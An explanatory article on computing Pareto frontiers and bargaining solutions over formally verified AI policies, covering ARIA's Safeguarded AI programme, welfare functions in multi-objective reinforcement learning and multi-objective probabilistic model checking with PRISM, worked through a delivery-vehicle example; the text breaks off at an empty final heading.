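# Computing Pareto frontiers and bargaining outcomes over verified AI policies

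## What is being computed, and from what

Several parties with a stake in one AI system often want it to behave differently. For example, a company that runs automated delivery vehicles wants fast deliveries, while people who live along the route want slow and careful driving. The vehicles can follow only one set of instructions. If the parties can write down how the surroundings respond to the system's actions, how much each party values the results, and which results each refuses to accept, much of the search for a compromise becomes a mathematical problem that a computer can work on.

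The computer searches for a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It discards any policy if another would make one party better off without making any other party worse off. It then selects one of the remaining policies using a bargaining rule, a formula for dividing the benefits of agreement that the parties have accepted in advance. Finally, it proves that the selected policy stays within everyone's limits. The techniques come from planning under uncertainty, the economic theory of bargaining, and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. The parties, their scores, the outcome if talks fail, and the bargaining rule are all inputs, and the computation cannot correct a bad input.

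### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard formulation of the idea of proving an AI system acceptable rather than only testing it. It defines a family of approaches that use three parts to produce a quantitative safety guarantee for a system. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

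That evidence can vary in strength. At best it is a formal proof covering all inputs. It may also be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. The definition also says that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and any simplifications it needs should be cautious ones. It should also handle both ordinary risk, where the modeller can state probabilities, and "Knightian" uncertainty, where the modeller cannot.

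Policies are worth verifying because tests can find failures but can't rule out further ones. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that estimate no longer holds if conditions change, for example if other drivers grow more aggressive around such cars. Proofs have a related weakness, because a proof about a model doesn't cover things that happen in the world but are missing from the model. However, a proof's assumptions are written down, so the parties can at least argue about them.

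A specification sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Usually many policies are acceptable, and the parties will disagree about which to use. Settling that disagreement requires a further component.

### The bargaining solver and ARIA's programme

David Dalrymple (davidad) had sketched such a component in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft that was circulating by December 2022. He splits the building of a powerful AI system into many smaller services. Some help people write down a world model and their own preferences. A learning system then searches for policies that do well under various weightings of those preferences. The "bargaining solver" calculates how much each stakeholder would get from each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution, with any random draw taken from a public source that everyone can verify. Stakeholders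 then receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide whether to deploy it by something like a weighted majority vote. Dalrymple describes the solver in only one sentence and specifies neither a bargaining rule nor an algorithm.

In March 2024 davidad added a note that his newer plan for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, had largely superseded the draft. That plan became Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme with davidad as its first director. Heitzig (2024) pointed out to a mailing list of researchers in social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences can yield a collective decision, that the plan named their field as part of its method (*ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*).

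The solver became a research task that October. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. Under the heading "quantitative bargaining solutions", ARIA asked how to handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, preferences and risk tolerance. It gave two examples of what might help. The first was a method for merging several parties' requirements, of the form "reach this, avoid that", into one overall score for a course of events. The second was a framework for exploring the Pareto frontier by offline multi-objective reinforcement learning (learning from recorded data when reward is a list of numbers instead of one number), then finding the policy that implements the bargaining solution "in a reasonable number of iterations". Exploring the frontier takes more computation than merging, but it leaves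 the trade-off open until the options are known, whereas merging settles it before anyone has seen what is achievable.

The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists six funded teams, with subjects ranging from law-following AI to privacy-preserving verification. The project closest to the bargaining solver is *Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach* (ASPAI), led by the social choice theorist Markus Brill.

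The programme has since changed course. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA therefore cancelled the selection of a team to build specialised machine learning for the programme and decided to broaden its mathematical toolkit. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she puts the redirected money at £18 million and adds a second reason for the change, that timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper" workflow, in which powerful AI acts only through verified safeguards, had become less likely. According to ARIA's current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects and has dropped a planned call for applications in cyber-physical systems,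 where software controls physical processes.

Bargaining formally remains part of the programme after these changes. ARIA did not change the existing contracts or objectives in the tooling area, and Ammann still lists quantitative bargaining solutions among the open problems, now including cases where information about people's preferences is partial or uncertain. The tooling area is fully funded, and the programme ends in late 2027. The turn to cybersecurity probably matters more for this topic than the budget does, because a proof that a firewall works leaves the parties little to bargain over. They would have a great deal to bargain over in dispatching electricity or triaging patients, but those uses remain on Ammann's list only as possibilities.

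ASPAI's two papers from 2026 address related questions. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should permit at all, leaving the final choice for later. Each voter reports a utility for every option and the set of options she finds acceptable. One of their rules protects minorities by letting a group that makes up a share $s/n$ of the voters block an option if every member disapproves of it and they all prefer the same set of options to it, where that set contains more than $1 - s/n$ of all options. A quarter of the voters can thus block an option they all disapprove of if they agree that more than three quarters of the options are better. Simple majority approval lacks this protection. In a dataset of AI answers to ethical prompts, it permitted at least one option that a group could have blocked in 50 of 319 cases.

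This is close to the question of which limits a negotiated policy must respect. Dong and colleagues have efficient algorithms for finite lists of options, but computing the whole permitted set for an infinite number of options is still an open problem. That problem arises here because there are infinitely many policies that may act at random.

In the second paper, *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) treat two methods of training language models on human comparisons as voting rules that turn a starting distribution over answers into a new one. They prove that Direct Preference Optimization always satisfies monotonicity, roughly the principle that more support should never hurt an answer, while Nash Learning from Human Feedback violates it exactly when a parameter tying the model to its starting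 distribution is below a certain bound. They checked all their results in the proof checker Lean. The setting has no disagreement point and no model of how actions change the world. Neither paper computes a frontier or a bargaining solution over policies, so the methods for that have to come from other work.

### The basic definitions

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, study the setting needed here: one shared world, several individuals with different reward functions, and one collective policy to find. The world model is a **Markov decision process** (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and for each state $s$ and action $a$ the probability of moving to each next state $s'$:

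$$P(s' \mid s, a)$$

A **policy** $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each action $a$ after a history $h$ of states and actions. A deterministic policy always gives one action probability 1. Many policies ignore everything in $h$ except the current state.

Each party $i$ has a reward $r_i(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the simplest case its score is the expected total reward up to a final time $T$. The **value vector** lists the scores of all $n$ parties:

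$$V(\pi) = (V_1(\pi), \dots, V_n(\pi)), \qquad V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_i(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

A limit, unlike a score, is a condition that a policy either meets or fails, such as a collision probability of at most one in a thousand. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that meet every party's limits.

A policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ is **Pareto-optimal** when no other policy in $\Pi$ is better for one party and at least as good for all the others. In symbols, there is no $\pi' \in \Pi$ with

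$$V_j(\pi') \ge V_j(\pi) \text{ for all } j \quad \text{and} \quad V_i(\pi') > V_i(\pi) \text{ for some } i$$

The **Pareto frontier** is the set of value vectors of all such policies:

$$F = \{V(\pi) : \pi \in \Pi \text{ is Pareto-optimal}\}$$

The frontier depends on the limits. If one party adds a new limit, some policies drop out of $\Pi$, and the best remaining compromise may be worse for everyone.

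The **disagreement point** $d = (d_1, \dots, d_n)$ lists the scores the parties get if they reach no agreement. A party's **gain** from a policy $\pi$ is its score minus its disagreement score, $g_i(\pi) = V_i(\pi) - d_i$. Bargaining rules select only from policies that give nobody a negative gain, and the three common rules differ in what they maximize.

The **Nash solution** has the largest product of gains:

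$$\max_{\pi} \; g_1(\pi) \times g_2(\pi) \times \dots \times g_n(\pi)$$

The **egalitarian solution** makes the smallest gain as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_i \; g_i(\pi)$$

The **Kalai–Smorodinsky solution** starts from the best gain $m_i$ that each party could have had if the choice were its alone, still with no negative gain for anyone else. It gives every party the same share $t$ of that best gain and makes the share as large as possible:

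$$\max_{\pi} \; t \quad \text{such that} \quad g_i(\pi) = t \, m_i \text{ for all } i$$

Of the three solutions, only the egalitarian one depends on the units used to measure each party's gains. If the operator counts in pence instead of pounds, its gains all grow a hundredfold. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still select the same policy, because the change multiplies every product by the same number and leaves every share unchanged. The egalitarian solution may select a different one, so it makes sense only where a point for one party is comparable to a point for another.

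### The operator and the residents

Suppose the delivery company, the operator, negotiates with the residents of one district. If they fail to agree, the vehicles stay in the depot and both sides score 0, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). They are considering three deterministic policies, all of which meet both sides' limits.

| Policy | Operator's score | Residents' score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
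| Balanced | 6 | 4 |
| Careful | 0 | 6 |

On a graph with the operator's score on the horizontal axis and the residents' score on the vertical axis, Careful is at (0, 6), Balanced is at (6, 4), and Fast is at (10, 0). No policy beats another for both sides, so all three are Pareto-optimal.

If the parties can choose only among these three policies, the frontier is three points. If they can also agree on a lottery, a random choice among policies with stated probabilities, and judge it by its average scores, the frontier becomes two straight segments, from Careful to Balanced and from Balanced to Fast. The residents give up one point for every three the operator gains along the first segment, and one point for each point gained along the second. The frontier has an outward corner at Balanced because a lottery with a 60% chance of Fast and a 40% chance of Careful also gives the operator 6 on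 average, but leaves the residents with 2.4 instead of 4. At each end of the frontier, one side does no better than it would with no deal.

This takes only a minute to draw because the policies and their scores are already listed. Real problems don't come with such a list. A world with only 20 states and three actions in each has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state.

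The work therefore goes in stages. The first stage turns what each party cares about into a number that a computer can evaluate for any policy in the model. Next, the computer finds the frontier, or enough of it to work with, without listing every policy. A bargaining rule then chooses a point, and with it a policy or a lottery. The chosen policy is then checked against every party's limits, although some methods build the limits into the search from the start. The last stage is to prove the result to people who did not run the search. Ammann wants AI to do the hard searching and a small, trusted program to do the checking. The search must therefore deliver its answer with a certificate, which is data that lets the checker confirm the result without repeating the work.

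## Scoring a policy for each party, and when it must remember the past

The same policy can turn out well for a party in one run and badly in the next, because chance affects how the world responds. Let $R_i$ be party $i$'s total reward in a single run. The policy's score for party $i$, $V_i(\pi)$, is the average of $R_i$ over all the runs the policy could produce. Before searching for a policy, the analyst must decide whether to apply the bargaining rule to these averages or to the rewards in each run.

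Either way the analyst needs a welfare function $W$, which turns a list of gains into one number. For the Nash solution it is the product of the gains, or a root of the product, and for the egalitarian solution it is the smallest gain. To keep the formulas short, suppose every party's disagreement score is 0, so that scores and gains are the same. The **welfare of expectations** averages first:

$$W\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_n]\big)$$

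The **expected welfare** applies $W$ to each run and averages afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[W(R_1, \dots, R_n)\big]$$

Papers on multi-objective reinforcement learning call these the scalarized expected return (SER) and the expected scalarized return (ESR). If $W$ is a weighted sum, they are equal. If $W$ is concave, meaning that it favours balance, the ESR is never larger than the SER. The smallest gain and the square root of the product of two parties' gains are both concave.

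### Which of the two to use

In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) give the usual advice, which is to use expected welfare when a single execution matters and welfare of expectations when the policy runs many times and rewards add up. Delivery vehicles go out every day, so residents who do badly on Monday can do well on Tuesday. A plan for distributing scarce vaccine in one epidemic runs once, so people who get nothing have no later run in which to do better.

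Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, prefer expected welfare to the welfare of expectations because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run. They compare a policy that gives one unit to one of two parties at random with a policy that always gives each party slightly less than half a unit, say 0.4. With the square root of the product as $W$, the random policy has the higher welfare of expectations, 0.5 against 0.4. But it leaves one party with nothing in every run, so its expected welfare is 0, while the other policy's is still 0.4.

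Maximizing expected welfare here selects a policy that is not Pareto-optimal in average scores, because both parties average 0.4 under it and 0.5 under the random policy. If the scores already reflect how each party feels about risk, both would choose the random policy, and it is hard to see whom the analyst would serve by overruling them.

One solution is to build risk aversion into each party's own score. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives of the form $G(\mathbb{E}_\pi[F(R)])$, where $F$ transforms the totals of each run and $G$ combines the averages. Suppose a party's satisfaction is the square root of what it receives. The random policy is then worth 0.5 on average to each party and the certain 0.4 is worth about 0.63, so each party prefers certainty by its own score. The bargaining rule can still use averages, and Pareto-optimality keeps its meaning.

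An analyst who chooses expected welfare must also choose the exact form of $W$. Maximizing a product, its square root or its logarithm selects the same policy when $W$ is applied to average gains, but can select different policies when $W is applied to each run and then averaged. For example, suppose one policy gives (2, 2) for certain and another gives an even chance of (1, 1) or (3, 3). The expected product is 4 for the first policy and 5 for the second. The expected square root is 2 for both, and the expected logarithm is higher for the first. Negative gains are also a problem, because a run in which two parties both lose has a positive product. Fan and colleagues avoid this by considering only policies whose accumulated rewards are never negative.

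In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish welfare at each step from welfare over the whole run. In their example, a controller assigns a task twice. Each time, giving it to one agent imposes a cost of 10 on that agent, while splitting it imposes a cost of 8 on each. Splitting the task both times minimizes the largest cost actually borne at each step, but each agent then bears 16 over the whole run, compared with 10 if they had taken turns.

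They also simulate a transit operator that shares four spare buses between a city and a suburb for a week, aiming to help whichever zone gains less. Policies based on averages treated the zones almost equally in a typical week but left a large gap when city demand was high every day. The policy that maximized expected welfare over the whole week tracked past allocations and compensated for them, which substantially reduced the final gap in both cases.

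### An example where memory matters

Suppose nature gives one unit to A or B with equal probability. The policy then gives one more unit to A or B, but the state does not record who got the first. Welfare is again the square root of the product.

A policy that looks back at the history can give the second unit to whoever missed out. Every run then ends at (1, 1), and the expected welfare is 1. A policy that sees only the state must give the second unit to A with some fixed probability $p$. If A got the first unit, the run ends evenly with probability $1-p$, and if B got it, with probability $p$. All other runs end at (2, 0) or (0, 2), where welfare is 0. The expected welfare is therefore

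$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}p = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is.

| Who gets the second unit | Average scores | Welfare of expectations | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever missed the first | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| A or B, by a fair coin | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always A | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.5 |

The fair coin is as good as memory by average scores but only half as good by expected welfare, and the loss grows with the number of parties. In Fan and colleagues' version, one of $n$ parties, chosen at random, gets one unit, and the policy then gives one unit each to all but one of the parties. A policy that remembers who got the first unit scores 1, while a policy without memory scores at most $1/n$.

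### Why the Bellman recursion fails, and how to repair it

The standard way to find the best policy for a single reward is to work backwards from the last step. Let $U_t(s)$ be the most reward the policy can still expect from state $s$ at time $t$. The Bellman recursion computes it from the values one step later:

$$U_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

The recursion can ignore the past when rewards already collected add the same amount to every option, but with a nonlinear $W$ they don't. In the example, giving the second unit to A produces a welfare of 0 if A got the first unit and 1 if B did, so no single number can describe the value of that action in that state.

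The repair is to make the accumulated rewards part of the state. Let $z$ be the list of what each party has received so far. The recursion starts after the last step with $U_{T+1}(s,z) = W(z)$ and works back:

$$U_t(s,z) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U_{t+1}\big(s',\, z + r(s,a)\big)$$

In the example, $z$ is (1, 0) or (0, 1) when the policy acts. The recursion selects B in the first case and A in the second, and both have value 1. Hall and colleagues explain that the policy needs only these running totals, not the full history.

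The ordinary recursion also fails for the welfare of expectations, but for a different reason. The value of an extra point for A depends on the average scores of the whole policy, which reflect what it does even in states that the current run will never reach, so the best action can't be chosen state by state. Memory doesn't help, though, because policies that depend only on the state and the time can reach every achievable list of average scores. These policies may have to randomize, as the fair coin does, and a convex program can find them.

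The enlarged state space grows exponentially with the number of parties. If there are $n$ parties and each one's running total can take $k$ values, the table has up to $|S| \times k^n$ entries for each step of the run. In a world with 20 states, 50 steps and a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, totals run from 0 to 50, so two parties need up to 2.6 million entries and five parties need up to 345 billion. Recording rewards to one decimal place raises the two-party figure to about 251 million. Doubling the number of steps instead raises it to about 20 million. Many of these combinations may never occur. Rounding the totals more coarsely lowers $k$, but the growth is still exponential.

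### How hard expected Nash welfare is

A better algorithm can't remove this computational burden in general. Fan and colleagues prove that maximizing expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, which means that approximating the maximum to within some constant factor is NP-hard. This holds even in a world with no randomness and few states.

Fan and colleagues' proof starts from the problem of dividing $m$ indivisible items among $n$ people so that the product of everyone's total value is as large as possible, where person $i$ values item $j$ at $u_{ij}$. Earlier work had shown that this problem is APX-hard. The proof turns each item into a state, and the system visits the states in order. In state $j$ the policy has $n$ actions, and action $i$ gives item $j$ to person $i$, who receives a reward of $u_{ij}$. At the end of the run, each person's accumulated reward equals the total value of their items.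 A method that found nearly optimal policies would therefore find nearly optimal divisions.

The difficulty arises because each item must go whole to one person. Memory plays no part, since the system visits each state only once. When a policy is judged by its averages, tossing a coin for an item counts as splitting it, and the best policy can be computed efficiently. Choosing expected welfare therefore means a much harder computation as well as a different idea of fairness.

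### Learning a policy that compensates

Fan and colleagues' own method, Welfare Q-Learning, avoids the enlarged table. Ordinary Q-learning estimates by trial and error how much reward will follow each action in each state. Their version stores a vector $Q(s,a)$ with one estimate per party, and keeps the rewards accrued so far, $z$, outside the table. At step $t$ it selects the action that maximizes

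$$W\big(z + \gamma^t Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the two-unit example this gives the second unit to whoever lacks one. The table needs only $|S| \times |A| \times n$ numbers.

With this saving, the algorithm is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. When it updates the table, it picks the best next action as if nobody had received anything yet, so its estimates describe a future that may not be the best one for the current totals.

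Their proof that the table always converges has a gap. It relies on every update bringing any two tables closer together, but an update can move them further apart when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose two actions have estimated values of (4, 1) and (1, 4), which give equal Nash welfare. A tiny change in the estimates can switch the choice from one action to the other and move each party's entry by almost 3 points. The method may still converge in practice, and it did in their experiments, though more slowly with more parties.

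Those experiments averaged results over 50 runs, with 10,000 steps in each episode. In the first, a taxi that carries one passenger at a time earns 30 points for a delivery, credited to the route it served, and loses 10 for an invalid pick-up or drop-off. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest average reward. The best weighted sum had the highest average reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights led the taxi to serve every route. Switching between policies that each served one route came close to Welfare Q-Learning, but only after a search found the best switching interval, 227 steps. Welfare Q-Learning did worse on both measures when it used the same learned table without the running totals.

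The second experiment had an agent collect gold, gems and swords on a 5 × 5 grid. Switching between policies did clearly worse on Nash welfare, since an agent looking only for gold walks past nearby gems. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for a sword from 10 to 50, the weighted-sum policy turned to swords and neglected gems, while the Nash policy collected roughly the same mix as before. Both worlds are small, and the experiments compare the algorithm with simpler methods rather than a known optimum, so the results are stronger evidence for remembering the past than for this particular algorithm.

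### Later algorithms and guarantees

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, provide the missing guarantee with an algorithm that includes time and accumulated reward in its recursion. It computes an approximately optimal policy in pseudopolynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the size of the numbers in the problem, but not necessarily in how many digits they have. The guarantee requires a smooth welfare function and a constant number of parties, so it doesn't contradict the hardness result, which lets the number of parties grow. This is probably the most useful positive result for a negotiation between two or three parties.

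For parties that have not settled on a welfare function, Kim, Moondra and colleagues compute a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every function in a family running from the egalitarian to the plain average. The result covers welfare scored on averages and on single runs. However, their algorithm assumes a subroutine that finds the best policy for any given function, and for expected welfare that subroutine has to solve the hard problem.

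Other work addresses problems too large to solve with tables. *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* (2025) reports that earlier policy-learning methods for expected welfare have high variance, require tuning many settings and learn slowly, and it proposes a replacement. Hall and colleagues still list efficient and reliable learning in large problems of this kind as an open question.

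AETDICE, the method of Kim, Suh and colleagues, learns from recorded data without further trials. It gives each action a reward equal to the change it makes in the transformed totals:

$$\tilde r = F\big(z + r(s,a)\big) - F(z)$$

At the first step the reward is $F(r(s,a))$. Over a run the intermediate terms cancel and the sum is $F(R)$, so ordinary methods for additive rewards apply again in the enlarged state space. The learner also gets a signal at every step instead of only at the end.

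In a taxi world with two groups of passengers, the policy trained for expected welfare served both groups in all 100 episodes. The policy trained for welfare of expectations served only one group per episode and balanced the groups only across episodes. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, the objective combined a nonlinear $F$ with a logarithmic $G$. AETDICE scored 13.69 and the best alternative scored 13.05, which means AETDICE's product of average utilities was nearly twice as large.

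In another experiment, a walking robot trained for energy efficiency fell in 21.3% of episodes, and adding a score for staying upright cut this to 1.7%. A party that had insisted on at most 1% would still have to refuse the policy, because a score lets safety be traded against other goals, which a fixed limit would not allow. AETDICE also needs recorded data that covers the accumulated rewards as well as the states and actions. It stays close to the behavior in that data, so it can't learn how to help a party that is far behind catch up if the data includes no such cases.

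### Parties with different beliefs

Memory can also matter when the parties disagree about how the world works. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Suppose Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each expects a value of 27 from this bet, so both prefer it to an even split, which gives each of them 20.

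No fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities produces this policy. Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead weight party $j$, after the observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far, in proportion to

$$w_j \, P_j(o \mid a)$$

Here $w_j$ is the party's starting weight and $P_j(o \mid a)$ is the probability it gave to those observations. With equal starting weights, seeing red raises Alice's weight to 0.9. Any weight above two thirds gives her the whole cake.

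In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling such bets. The theory assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch adds that the theory does not guarantee each party at least what it would get without a deal, and that parties may gain by misreporting their beliefs. If the parties accept a single world model, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights stay fixed.

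## Computing trade-offs with a probabilistic model checker

If the parties accept the same world model and judge policies by their average scores, they can compute their trade-offs with existing software called probabilistic model checkers. A probabilistic model checker takes a model of a partly random system and a precise question about it, and computes the answer from all the states the system can reach. Engineers use these tools on communication protocols, job schedulers and power controllers. Two leading tools are PRISM and Storm.

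Users describe each part of the system in PRISM's modelling language as a module with a few variables and rules, rather than typing in a table of transition probabilities. For example, one rule might be that a vehicle waiting at a junction moves on with probability 0.9 and keeps waiting with probability 0.1. PRISM combines the modules into one Markov decision process. Users also attach rewards to states and actions, here with one set of rewards for each party. The output is a yes or no, a number or a curve, and PRISM can also construct a policy that achieves it.

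### Three questions about several scores

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, distinguish three types of query. An **achievability query** checks whether one policy can meet all of several thresholds. In the delivery example, with lotteries allowed, the operator can have at least 7 while the residents have at least 2.5, but 7 and 3.5 are not achievable together. A **numerical query** fixes thresholds for all the scores but one and finds the best achievable value of the remaining one. If the operator must have at least 7, the residents can get at most 3. A **Pareto query** computes the whole frontier, which in the example is the two segments from Careful to Balanced and from Balanced to Fast.

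The thresholds can apply to probabilities as well as expected totals, and they can have a deadline, such as a collision probability of at most 0.001 within the first 100 steps. To treat a probability as a score, the program adds a reward of 1 the first time a run reaches the event, so the expected total reward equals the event's probability. The same computation can therefore include both the limits that parties insist on and the scores they want to raise.

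All three queries rely on the achievable value vectors forming a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. It has no dents because a lottery over two policies can achieve any point on the straight line between their value vectors. The corners come from policies that never randomize, so an algorithm can search for the corners and use lotteries to reach the other points.

### Requirements about the order of events

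Some limits concern the order of events rather than a total. Residents might demand that after someone presses an emergency button, the vehicle does not move until an inspector resets it, or that every street gets a delivery again and again. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such requirements with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) showed in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* how to find a policy that meets several of these requirements, each with its own minimum probability.

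The program first translates each requirement into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run step by step and records only what matters for that requirement. For the emergency button, three states are enough: free to move, stopped, and violated. The program then builds a product model, in which each state combines a state of the world with the current state of every automaton. The current product state therefore shows whether someone has pressed the button, so a policy can use that information without access to earlier states. This works like adding running totals to the state, but it tracks events instead of rewards.

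Requirements about the indefinite future, such as that an event happens again and again, need another step. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, within which a policy can stay for ever while moving between all the states. With probability 1, a run eventually settles in an end component, and the states it keeps visiting there determine whether it satisfies the requirement. The program can therefore replace each such requirement with the goal of reaching an end component where the policy can satisfy it. Etessami and colleagues solve the resulting reachability problem by linear programming.

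Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, give an example in which three processes in a ring pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens merge when they meet. Once one token is left, it circulates forever, so the three states with one token form an end component. Gerlach and colleagues collapse these states into one and add an exit labelled with the processes that hold the token infinitely often. In a faulty version, one process never passes the token on, and the label contains only that process. Both versions are certain to end with a single token, so checking only that goal would not reveal that one process in the faulty version keeps the shared resource permanently.

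The running time is polynomial in the size of the model but, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the LTL requirements. Etessami and colleagues point out that this is no worse than for a single requirement, and that the model is usually far larger than the requirements. The number of requirements can be a bigger problem, because Forejt and colleagues' reduction records which of $n$ targets a run has already reached, and this multiplies the number of states by up to $2^n$. Ten parties with one target each could enlarge the model about a thousandfold, and twenty parties about a millionfold.

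Gerlach and colleagues found the same pattern for requirements that compare or add up the probabilities of several events, for example that two districts must be equally likely to get a delivery. Their algorithm's running time is exponential only in the number of different target sets. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. The difficulty disappears under some mild conditions. For example, if a run that reaches a target always stays there, the program has no combinations of targets to track.

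### Finding the frontier by refining the weights

Listing every corner of the frontier can take too long even with two objectives. Etessami and colleagues construct models with $n$ states whose frontiers have at least $n^{c \log n}$ corners for some constant $c$, which grows faster than any polynomial. Forejt and colleagues therefore approximate the frontier from both sides until the gap between the two approximations is small enough. For two parties, their method works as follows.

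1. **Solve a weighted sum.** Choose weights $w = (w_1, w_2)$ that are not negative and add up to 1. Value iteration then applies the Bellman recursion to the weighted reward $\sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a)$. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeats the update until the values settle. The maximizing actions form a policy, and the program also computes each party's own score under that policy. The two scores give a point $q$.

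2. **Extend the inner bound.** Lotteries over the policies found so far achieve every point on the lines between them. Everything on or below those lines is within reach.

3. **Tighten the outer bound.** No policy has a higher weighted sum than $q$, so every achievable value vector $v$ satisfies $w \cdot v \le w \cdot q$. On a graph this is a straight line through $q$ with nothing achievable beyond it.

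4. **Choose the next weights.** Take two neighbouring points found so far. Their outer lines cross at the furthest point the frontier could still reach between them. If that crossing is further from the inner bound than the tolerance allows, choose the weights that give both neighbours the same weighted score. Any policy that scores higher must lie beyond the line joining them.

5. **Stop** when no such gap is left.

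For the delivery vehicles, weights of (1, 0) count only the operator's score and return Fast, at (10, 0). Weights of (0, 1) return Careful, at (0, 6). At this point, the outer bound only limits the operator to 10 and the residents to 6, so the frontier could still reach (10, 6). Weights of (0.375, 0.625) give Fast and Careful the same weighted score, 3.75. Solving with these weights finds Balanced, which scores 4.75.

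Two pairs of neighbours now need checking. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) give both Balanced and Fast a score of 5, and no policy does better. Weights of (0.25, 0.75) give both Careful and Balanced 4.5, and again no policy does better. The inner and outer bounds now coincide, so five solves have produced the exact frontier.

| Weights (operator, residents) | Best weighted score | Policies that reach it | Largest remaining gap |
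|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | Fast | not yet defined |
| (0, 1) | 6 | Careful | 5.14 |
| (0.375, 0.625) | 4.75 | Balanced | 1.13 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | Balanced, Fast | 0.84 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 4.5 | Careful, Balanced | 0 |

The last two solves find no new policy, but they confirm that the list is complete. Parties willing to accept an error of 1.2 could have stopped after three solves. The two starting weights need care because the solver ignores any party whose weight is zero. If another policy also gave the operator 10 but gave the residents 1 instead of 0, the solver might still return Fast, which would then not be Pareto-optimal.

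Achievability queries use the same steps but direct the search toward the requested point. Suppose the parties ask for (7, 3.5). With weights of (0.5, 0.5), this point scores 5.25, but the best policy scores only 5. The request is therefore impossible, and the weights can serve as a certificate. For (7, 3), the program returns a lottery that picks Balanced with probability 0.75 and Fast with probability 0.25 at the start, then follows the chosen policy throughout.

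### Speed compared with linear programming

Forejt and colleagues built the method into PRISM and compared it with a linear-programming implementation from the year before. They used a PC with 8 GB of memory. The table shows some of their results with two objectives.

| Model | States | Numerical query, linear programming | Numerical query, value iteration | Whole frontier, value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
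| Task scheduler | 31,965 | 59 s | 6.1 s | 8.1 s |
| Consensus protocol | 61,017 | 144 s | 0.9 s | 1.1 s |
| Team formation | 96,665 | 12 s | 1.1 s | 1.7 s |
| Consensus protocol | 181,129 | out of memory | 2.8 s | 3.4 s |
| Team formation | 907,993 | out of memory | 5.7 s | 12.7 s |
| Task scheduler | 2,457,510 | out of memory | 3,939 s | 5,362 s |

Computing the whole frontier often took little more computation than a single query. It needed at most 11 solves in any of the two-objective models, although in theory the number can be exponential. Adding a third objective to the largest team-formation model raised the number of points from 6 to 57 and the time from 13 to 142 seconds. Value iteration also handles deadlines directly by counting down the remaining steps, which the linear-programming tool could not do.

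### Current tools and larger numbers of parties

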